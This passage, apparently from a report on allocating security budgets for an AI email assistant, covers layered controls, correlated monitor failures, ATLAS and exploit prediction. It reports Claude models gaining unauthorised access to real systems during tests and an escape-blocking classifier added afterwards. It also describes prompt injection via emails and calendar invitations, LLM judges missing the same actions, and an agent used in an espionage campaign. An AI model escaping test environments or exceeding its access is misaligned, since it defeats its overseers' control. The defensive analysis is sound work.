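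A company rarely needs the shortcut, because five controls form only 32 sets and 20 form about a million, which a laptop can check in seconds. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Security Control Selection*, Léveillé and Jaskolka (2024) also account for dependencies between controls, so their calculation considers only combinations that would work. For example, if plugin approval needed a log that the company doesn't keep, every set with plugin approval would have to include the cost of the log.

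### Why no fixed split between layers is right

In the original calculation, the best set puts 7 units into the application layer, 1 into infrastructure and none into the model layer. After the retest, which changed only one measurement, the best set puts 4 units into the model layer, 4 into infrastructure and none into the application layer. A rule such as "a third for each layer" would have been wrong both times.

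The split also depends on the size of the budget. With 11 units, the best choice under the original figures would be to add network limits to the best set, leaving a loss of 45. With 15 units, which is only 7% of the expected loss, the company could buy everything, leaving a loss of 29. The seven units between 8 and 15 would save 33, so the marginal rule supports asking for a larger budget.

The answer changes well before the tool restriction's share reaches 0.5. Above 0.3, network limits are a better buy than plugin approval, and above about 0.33 the classifier replaces the tool restriction too. The company can use these thresholds to work out how much testing it needs. Suppose it estimated the 0.2 by replaying 20 attacks that had worked without the restriction, and 4 still succeeded. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.44, which is too wide to show which set is best.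 If 20 of 100 succeeded, the interval would be about 0.13 to 0.29, which narrowly supports the original choice because it stays below 0.3.

The two leading sets are also close enough that indirect costs could change which one is better. If plugin approval cost staff $40,000 a year more in lost work than the network limits did, its advantage would disappear. It would also disappear if the yearly loss from hostile plugins were below 40 instead of 60, and few companies could estimate that loss so precisely. Login protection is in the best set before and after the retest, so the company can buy it immediately and spend a few weeks checking the rest.

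### When the shares don't multiply

As with the steps of an attack path, multiplying shares is right only if the controls fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that this arithmetic is the whole case for layered defence and needs correcting where independence fails. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the correction for two controls that examine the same input and either stop an attack or miss it:

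share left by both = r₁r₂ + ρ√(r₁(1 − r₁)r₂(1 − r₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two controls' failures. It is higher when the controls miss the same attacks more often. If ρ is 0, the shares multiply as before.

After the retest, the best set used both the classifier and the network limits against data theft. The shares of loss they leave, 0.5 and 0.6, multiply to 0.3. If ρ were about 0.33, the two would leave 0.38 instead, and the total remaining loss would rise from 74 to 82. The company would then do equally well with plugin approval in place of the network limits. That set never uses two controls against one threat, so its total doesn't depend on multiplying shares. The same is true of the original best set, whose total is 62.

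Whether a correlation of 0.33 is likely depends on the type of control. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether an agent may carry out an action, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time, a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, and combining it with one judge reduced the misses to 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

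The company's classifier and network limits are more like the second pair, since a network limit doesn't interpret text. This similarity is a reason to keep multiplying their shares for now. But Yang's test had no adaptive attacker, and the developers had improved the rules using some of the same test cases. On a separate collection of actions, the rules missed 53%.

Yang also found that a control's accuracy when tested alone was a poor guide to what it added to the other controls. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the actions when used alone, caught a few of the actions the judges had let through.

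Engineers have long known about shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also reports a newer study in which five language models voted on the answers to programming problems. Voting improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent models.

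A second control whose failures overlap with the first's is still useful if it stops some attacks that the first misses. But the company can't reliably calculate that benefit from separate tests of each control. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared such calculations with attacks on a complete set of safeguards, and wherever the results were precise enough to compare, the calculations underestimated how many attacks would succeed. Before the company commits its money, the red team should attack the chosen set with every control switched on.

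### How Anthropic moved its staff in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes a reallocation that began in early April. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and agents inside the company had outgrown the existing methods for controlling access and monitoring activity.

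Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training models to helping with safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Most of the results Anthropic lists belong to the infrastructure layer. The company reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify one another's identity. That emphasis makes sense for a developer because it has weights to protect, but a company that rents its model would have less reason to copy it.

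Anthropic's spring effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. On July 30, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, in an outside organisation's test environment that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic says it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. An optimisation is also vulnerable to oversights like this, because it can't assign money to a threat that nobody has entered.

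After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It used the time to add a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. It also moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation, and now requires testers to state each exercise's limits in the prompt and check that the environment is sealed. These measures work at different layers, so a single configuration mistake should no longer be enough to cause an incident.

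The staff transfers came before the incidents and the pauses came after them, so the transfers can't have been Anthropic's response to the incidents. Anthropic also gives no sums of money and doesn't say how many engineers stayed in their old jobs, so another company can't work out a percentage from its account. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 SANS Institute survey of security budgets for industrial control systems, in which 55% of respondents reported a substantial rise over two years. That figure doesn't help a company decide how to divide its budget.

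### Money to set aside before optimising

Some safeguards should be in place regardless of the calculation's result. Expected loss is a poor guide to an event that could bankrupt the company or kill someone, which is why Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses. The law or a contract may also require a particular control. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends using fixed rules outside the model, such as narrow permissions, wherever possible. Many such rules are cheap and easy to audit, so they are good candidates for the minimum set of safeguards.

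Managers can still use the model to estimate how much a minimum requirement adds to expected loss. In the example, the best set does nothing about harmful output. If managers insist on some protection there, the company has to buy the classifier, and the best set that includes it leaves 74 instead of 62, or $120,000 a year in extra expected loss elsewhere. Managers should know this figure, though they may reasonably accept it if the output could injure a customer.

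A minimum can also protect against attackers who change targets. *Optimizing Investments in Cyber Hygiene for Protecting Healthcare Users* (2020) points out that a plain knapsack calculation ignores the attacker's behaviour. Fielder and colleagues instead try to limit the damage at the weakest target, since an attacker may go there. On a model network with seven controls and 12 vulnerabilities, they compared a game between attacker and defender, a plain knapsack, and a hybrid of the two. The game generally protected the weakest target best on small budgets, while the hybrid did better on larger ones. When controls had no indirect costs, the hybrid and the plain knapsack produced identical results. In the email example, the set with the lowest total loss also has the smallest maximum loss from any one threat, 20, so the company doesn't have to choose between the two aims.

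Detection and recovery need their own money because they also work against threats nobody listed. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear power, where safety depends on surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable operation. According to a congressional letter published by Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

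The value of faster detection depends on how quickly the loss builds up. If a hostile plugin leaks records steadily for 90 days, finding it after 30 days prevents two thirds of the loss. If an attacker copies the whole database in an hour, an alert the next morning prevents very little, and the money is better spent on limiting how many records one account can read. For recovery, the company needs at least a tested way to switch the assistant off, replace its credentials and remove poisoned instructions from its memory.

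It is also easy to spend a testing budget on tests that miss a serious problem. In a separate account of the incidents, Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave it no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it has since added tests for the behaviour. A company can estimate what such a test is worth before paying for it.

Suppose the company thinks the tool restriction's share is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5. Without more evidence, its best choice is the classifier, network limits and login protection, which leave 74 either way. If a test showed which share was right, there is a 50% chance that the company could switch to a set that leaves 62, which would bring the average down to 68. The test is therefore worth up to 6 units, or $60,000 a year for as long as the result stays valid.

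Taking the money for testing from the 8 units would be a mistake, because the best set of controls that costs 7 or less leaves 93. With 9 units in total, the company could spend the ninth on testing without giving anything up, since no set costing 9 or 10 improves on the best one at 8. A control can't be bought in part, so a fixed percentage for testing makes no more sense than a fixed percentage for each layer.

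### When to calculate again

The calculation goes out of date as soon as one of its important inputs changes. These events should prompt a new one:

| Event | What may change |
|---|---|
| A retest or a newly published bypass gives a different success rate | The share that the control leaves |
| The developer updates the model, or the provider serves a different version | The share for every control that depends on the model |
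| The assistant gets a new tool, plugin or source of data | The possible loss, the attack paths and perhaps the list of threats |
| Logs show more attempts, a similar company reports an attack, or ATLAS adds a relevant technique | The yearly loss from a threat |
| Someone finds a control switched off or bypassed | Its share, which rises towards 1 |
| Prices, staffing or complaints from users change | Direct and indirect costs |
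| Managers change the budget or a minimum safeguard | The sets the company can choose from |

Some of these changes are hard to notice. Yang requested one model as a judge but received a different version in 50 of 112 batches. In most of these cases, the change was visible only because the study had recorded the version for every call. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. In the email example, if a company chose the classifier, network limits and login protection but the classifier was off, its remaining loss would be 114 instead of 74.

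An attack is also a reason to review spending, even if it fails. Callegaro and colleagues extend the Gordon–Loeb model so that each attack makes another more likely for a while, and defences lose value with age. In their simulations, a firm that adjusts its spending after attacks does significantly better than one with a fixed plan. The simulations don't concern AI systems, but a new jailbreak or injection method probably produces a similar burst of attacks as attackers copy it. A company that waits for its annual budget meeting to adjust spending would respond after most of those attacks had happened.

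A company that redoes the calculation may also find that it should spend less. Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard (2021) show in *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* that a shift in technology could lower the best level of investment. For instance, if the next version of a rented model resists injection much better, the company may no longer need its own classifier.

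Most triggers won't change what the company should buy, so working out the thresholds in advance can save effort. The best set stays the same if a retest puts the tool restriction's share at 0.25, but changes if the result is 0.35. When deciding whether to switch, the company should count only the costs it can still avoid. If most of the tool restriction's cost was the developers' time to build it, and it now costs little to run, the company should keep it even though it works less well than expected.

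## Whether the approach is justified

Threat-informed defence has costs of its own. The company has to pay people to read ATLAS, attack its assistant, rank the results and repeat the work when something important changes. It could instead follow a standard checklist and spend that money on more controls. The argument for the extra work runs as follows:

- An organisation can't afford to fix every weakness, so it has to choose.
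- Attackers reuse techniques, so past attacks help to predict future ones.
- Techniques change more slowly than tools, so a defence against a technique lasts longer.
- Testing shows which techniques work against the organisation's own system.
- Controls chosen on this evidence therefore prevent more loss per dollar than controls chosen in other ways.

Most of these claims have better support for ordinary networks than for AI systems. Even if the first four are true, the conclusion fails if gathering the evidence takes more resources than the better choices save.

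### Scarce money and repeated attacks

The claim about money is the easiest to accept. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research that tracked open software flaws at hundreds of companies. The median company fixed 15.5% of them in a month, and a quarter of companies fixed less than 6.6%. AI systems add new weaknesses to this backlog. Even Anthropic, which has far more money than most organisations, had to stop developing most new features when it moved engineers into security.

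There is also good evidence that attackers of ordinary software exploit the same flaws repeatedly. Jacobs and colleagues used records from four sensor networks, covering July 2016 to December 2022. The sensors detected attacks on 12,243 of the 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%. The data contained 6.4 million records, each for one flaw on one day, so attackers used the average exploited flaw on more than 500 separate days. The true share of exploited flaws is probably higher, because the sensors mostly detect attacks that somebody has already programmed them to recognise.

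Public records of attacks on AI agents are much sparser, so the evidence that attackers reuse techniques is indirect. In the later Gray Swan competition, one participant's attack, a story about a simulation, worked in many scenarios and on most of the models. A criminal with an attack that works this widely has good reason to keep using it, although a competition can't show how many criminals do.

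The claim about testing is well justified for AI systems. The company learned something about its own assistant from the red team's emails that it couldn't have learned from other victims, though the finding applies only to the version the red team tested.

### Whether techniques are hard to change

The claim that techniques change slowly comes from a set of conference slides, *The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2014). Bianco explains why the pyramid's upper levels are harder for an attacker to replace. Replacing a tool takes time because the attacker has to test another one and learn to use it. Techniques are at the top because they reflect the attacker's training, and Bianco calls retraining "probably the hardest thing you can do once, let alone continually".

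In one of his examples, a team of defenders faced the same tool for more than a year. The attackers could easily change the part that communicated over the network, but the program behind it stayed the same. The defenders eventually noticed a distinctive signal that this program sent to keep its connection open, and could then detect the tool reliably. The example is a good illustration, but it concerns a tool rather than a technique, and the slides contain no measurements of how long attackers take to change techniques.

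Bianco's reasoning is weaker for attacks on language models, because some of them need very little training. A criminal who finds that the company blocks hostile emails can put the same instruction in a calendar invitation within minutes. Getting past a properly restricted database account takes much more work. A company shouldn't assume that every ATLAS technique is equally hard for attackers to replace. It could ask its red team to record how long it took to find another way in after a control stopped it.

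AI systems also change quickly. Much of ATLAS's recent growth concerns agents, and many of those techniques became possible because companies gave their models tools and memory. If the company lets its assistant browse the web, the company's ranking can go out of date in an afternoon, even if attackers have learned nothing new.

### What 832 banned accounts show

Attackers may also be able to avoid learning new techniques by asking an AI model to carry them out. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches their owners' actions to ATT&CK. The study covers attackers who used AI as a tool, not attacks on AI systems, so defenders can't use its counts to rank prompt injection or any other ATLAS technique.

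The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic says the gap is small because AI can now do technical work for attackers, which makes the number of techniques a poor guide to skill.

The number of techniques an actor uses is a poor guide to how dangerous that actor is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives each actor a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The correlation between this score and the number of techniques was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in risk scores.

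An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100. Its operators used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many. The operators were more dangerous because they had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to hacking tools and let it carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. ATT&CK had no identifier for this use of AI when Anthropic did the mapping, although MITRE has since added AI-enabled techniques.

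The stage at which attackers used AI was more informative. The 54 actors who used it for lateral movement through a network scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all actors.

These results somewhat weaken the argument behind the Pyramid of Pain. If a novice can use 16 techniques, switching to another may not take much effort. But the most common techniques changed little over the year, and the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. Attackers probably could have switched but mostly didn't, perhaps because their old methods still worked.

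Over the same period, the share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56%. A defender who tracked only how often attackers used each technique would have missed most of that change. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the increase. Anthropic also designed the score. It included only accounts for which it had enough detail, so the 832 accounts may not be typical even of the attackers it caught.

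### Predicting attacks that haven't happened yet

Critics of threat-informed defence argue that it prepares an organisation for the previous attack. A test by Jacobs and colleagues partly supports them. A defender who on December 1, 2022 had fixed only the flaws in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the American agency CISA would have fixed just 5.9% of the flaws that attackers used in the following 30 days. However, attackers did use 53.2% of the flaws in the catalogue during that time.

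A defender could instead have fixed every flaw with a working attack in Metasploit, a public toolkit that security testers use. That would have taken almost twice as many fixes, but it would have covered 14.9% of the flaws attackers used, and 60.5% of the fixes would have been for flaws attackers used. Metasploit was therefore a better predictor of the next month's exploitation than the official record of past exploitation.

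This comparison supports MITRE's decision to accept demonstrations as evidence in ATLAS. A company that filtered ATLAS for Realized techniques would rely on the same kind of list as a defender who fixed only the flaws in CISA's catalogue. The parallel isn't exact, because a criminal can download Metasploit and run its attacks immediately, but may need to do some work to copy a researcher's demonstration against an AI agent.

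Red teaming also makes the approach less dependent on past attacks, since testers can try an attack before any criminal does. But testers tend to find the weaknesses they know how to look for. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most AI companies' own red-teamers know little about linguistics, law or culture, and that most testing is in English. They add that most AI experts don't consider threats from insiders. If a company hires only specialists in writing hostile prompts, most of its findings will concern prompts, and prompts will look like its main problem when it ranks them.

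Majumdar and colleagues also repeat a concern from earlier research that red teaming can be more for show than for protection, because practitioners haven't agreed on its scope or how to assess the results. They recommend tracking each problem, ranking it by risk, fixing it and checking that the fix caused no new problems. These steps would make the exercise useful, but they wouldn't reveal problems the testers missed.

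A company can estimate how many it missed by using two teams that don't share results. Ecologists count animals in a similar way:

estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

If one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with six in common, the estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain to be found. If both teams have the same training, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The second team should therefore have different skills, for instance in cloud accounts or insider fraud.

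### Attackers who switch, and disasters with no record

An attacker who finds one technique blocked may try another, and how much this matters depends on how well the other one works. In the earlier example, blocking hostile emails still saved the company half the loss when every attacker switched to calendar invitations. The saving would disappear only if they all switched to a technique that worked as well as the emails. This could easily happen if the company leaves open a second route that needs the same skills, which is a reason to put controls where several routes meet.

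Jacobs and colleagues discuss the same problem for software flaws. If defenders all use the same scores, attackers could choose flaws with low scores because nobody is fixing them. Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence of this in 2023. Attackers may adapt more quickly when the target is a language model, and researchers who adapted their methods to published defences have beaten most of those defences. Some attackers will move on from the company to another, so the company's saving can be larger than the overall benefit.

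Rare disasters are harder to deal with. Suppose five developers each go five years without anyone stealing their model weights. As with a red-team test that has no successes, the true rate could still be above zero. At 95% confidence, it could be as high as about 11% a year for each developer, even if the risks are equal and independent and every developer would notice a theft. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety when few organisations are exposed. Studying past attacks can't solve this problem, so safeguards against these events belong in the minimum that a company funds before it optimises the rest of its budget.

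### How much basic security achieves

Another objection is that ordinary security would bring most of the benefit without any threat data. The budget example for the email assistant supports this. Two conventional controls, login protection and network and credential limits, together cost 4 units and reduce the expected loss from 220 units to 114. The best set of controls costs 8 units and reduces the loss to 62, so the two conventional controls achieve two thirds of the reduction for half the cost.

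If the company uses the other 4 units to add the tool restriction, the remaining loss is 66, compared with 93 if it adds plugin approval. At $10,000 per unit of loss, evidence that led the company to the better choice would be worth $270,000 a year. Finding the best set would save only another $40,000, so a company that paid more than that to perfect its ranking would lose money.

These figures are invented, but the larger share of Realized techniques among ATLAS's conventional entries also partly supports the objection. A small company that uses a finished AI product may need to do little beyond that baseline except disconnect data the product doesn't need.

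### Four other ways to set priorities

A compliance baseline, set by a law, a customer or an industry body, is the better method for a company with no security specialists, because somebody else has already done the research. It also gives customers something to check. But the people who wrote the baseline couldn't know that this company's assistant can read 40,000 customer records. The company should meet the baseline first, then use threat evidence to decide what to add.

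A company can also start with the assets whose loss would harm it most and protect them against all attackers. This works well when one asset accounts for most of the possible loss, as model weights may for a developer, or when there is little evidence about who might attack. It doesn't show which route an attacker would take, so the company could build strong defences around the database server and overlook the assistant's account. The two methods are easy to combine, because a list of valuable assets supplies the loss figures for the risk formula.

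Secure design means building a system without dangerous abilities, such as an assistant that can draft emails but not send them. This is usually the best method before a system exists, when excluding an ability may take only a line in the specification. Removing an ability is harder once staff rely on it, and a company that buys a finished product can rarely use this method. Threat evidence still helps designers decide which abilities are dangerous enough to leave out.

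Expert judgement can cover threats that have no useful record at all. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, used it to produce an agenda for the whole field. They drew up about 60 possible projects after interviewing five experts. A workshop of 14 people from industry, government and civil society then added ideas and rated each project's importance. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted how many existing efforts had the same aim. The final score was

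cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The project with the highest importance score, 46.89, was a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. The most cost-effective project was an open collection of security tools and guidance, which scored only 8.75 for importance but would take little effort. Both would probably have been missing from a threat-informed ranking, because neither is a direct response to an attack technique.

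The exact order of the projects deserves little weight. Gekker and colleagues converted importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to scores of −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. With 14 raters, changing a single 4 to a 5 raises a project's average by at least 6.4 points. Fewer than 12 points separate first place from tenth, so two raters could have moved the tenth project to the top by each changing a 4 to a 5. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their small groups make the scores sensitive to individual opinions.

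Three of them also have a commercial interest in the results. They work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, and standards for top-tier red teaming came near the top of the cost-effectiveness list. They disclosed this, and RAND, where several of the others work, gave independent reviewers the disclosure before the reviewers assessed the paper.

Expert judgement is more useful than incident data for threats such as state theft of model weights, or AI agents that attack the infrastructure they run on. It also suits projects that no single company would pay for. It is less useful for choosing between two filters, which a red team can test in a few days. A company can combine the two by asking experts for a range of probabilities where it has no data, then replacing their estimates when it gets test results.

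### What exploit prediction achieves

Conventional security provides a partial test of whether evidence about attackers improves priorities, because defenders can rank software flaws by severity (CVSS) or by the probability of exploitation within 30 days (the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS). According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), EPSS uses information such as the flaw's age, its vendor, online mentions and whether attack code is public.

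The developers of EPSS reported in 2023 that it had a large advantage over CVSS. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82.1% of the flaws that attackers used in the next 30 days, but would have meant fixing 58.1% of all published flaws. With EPSS, a defender could have achieved almost the same coverage by fixing 7.3%. A defender able to fix about 15% of all flaws would have covered 90.4% of those under attack by using EPSS, compared with 33.5% by using CVSS.

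In a harder test, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, imagined a team that could examine only 5% of new flaws. They reconstructed both scores as they stood 30 days after each flaw's publication, then counted how many flaws on each list CISA added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within the next 180 days.

| | March 17 to December 31, 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
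| New flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws CISA later added | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |
| Expected from a random choice | 2 | 0.6 |

EPSS did much better than CVSS in 2025 and about the same in early 2026, when there were too few cases to separate them. Both did better than chance, but together they missed more than half the flaws that CISA later added to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. Even in 2025, CISA later added fewer than one in 100 of the flaws on the EPSS list.

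The results probably look worse than the developers' because Martinuz and Ceravolo tested only new flaws and excluded any that CISA had already listed. The developers' test included old flaws that attackers had used for years, and continued use is easier to predict than first use. *FORGE* (2026) cites a similar finding by Parla that EPSS scores are often low or missing when serious flaws enter CISA's catalogue. The two tests also measured different outcomes, since CISA's catalogue includes only a small share of the flaws that sensors detect under attack.

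Ties caused many of the problems with CVSS. In 2025, 3,743 flaws tied at a score of 9.8 for 1,678 places on the list. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave the places to the flaws published earliest. Depending on which of the tied flaws a team chose, CVSS could have caught between three and nine. ATLAS's maturity labels would cause the same problem on a larger scale, since nearly half of the older techniques share the top label.

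EPSS is good evidence that data on attackers can improve a ranking, but a company can't use it to rank most weaknesses in its own AI assistant because it only scores flaws listed in the public vulnerability catalogue. OpenClaw's flaw is listed there, but a company's finding that its assistant obeys hidden instructions in emails normally isn't. EPSS's developers also had 6.4 million records of exploitation to learn from, whereas ATLAS has only a few dozen case studies.

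### From fewer attacks to smaller losses

These tests count exploited flaws and give one on a spare test machine the same weight as one on a payment server, so a defender could catch more exploited flaws than before and still lose more money. EPSS doesn't estimate the impact of an attack or account for an organisation's existing controls, so defenders often combine it with CVSS and other data, as *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes.

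It is hard to show that a way of setting priorities reduces losses. Companies that can afford a red team usually have better security staff too, so they might lose less with any method. They may also detect more attacks, which would make their record look worse. Assigning companies to methods at random would avoid both problems, but serious breaches are rare, so the trial would have to be large. Suppose 5% of companies that set priorities by severity have a serious AI breach each year, and threat-informed defence reduces that to 3%. A one-year trial would need about 1,500 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

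Researchers have run controlled comparisons of individual defences for AI systems. *SecureClaw*, for example, tested several on the same AgentDojo tasks. Such tests help a company choose between two controls, but they count successful attacks instead of losses and don't compare ways of setting priorities. Huang and colleagues came closer when they compared five projects before and after a set of improvements, but most of the improvements were assumed rather than made, and the result was a score rather than a measure of losses.

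A smaller trial could compare ways of setting priorities without waiting for real breaches. Researchers could give 20 teams copies of the same assistant and the same budget. Half would choose controls using ATLAS and their own red-team findings, and half would follow a compliance list. A separate red team that didn't know which method each team had used would then attack every copy, and the researchers would estimate the losses. Some attacks would have to be new, or the teams that had studied ATLAS would have an unfair advantage. The time those teams spent on research and testing should come out of their budget, because a company would have to pay for it.
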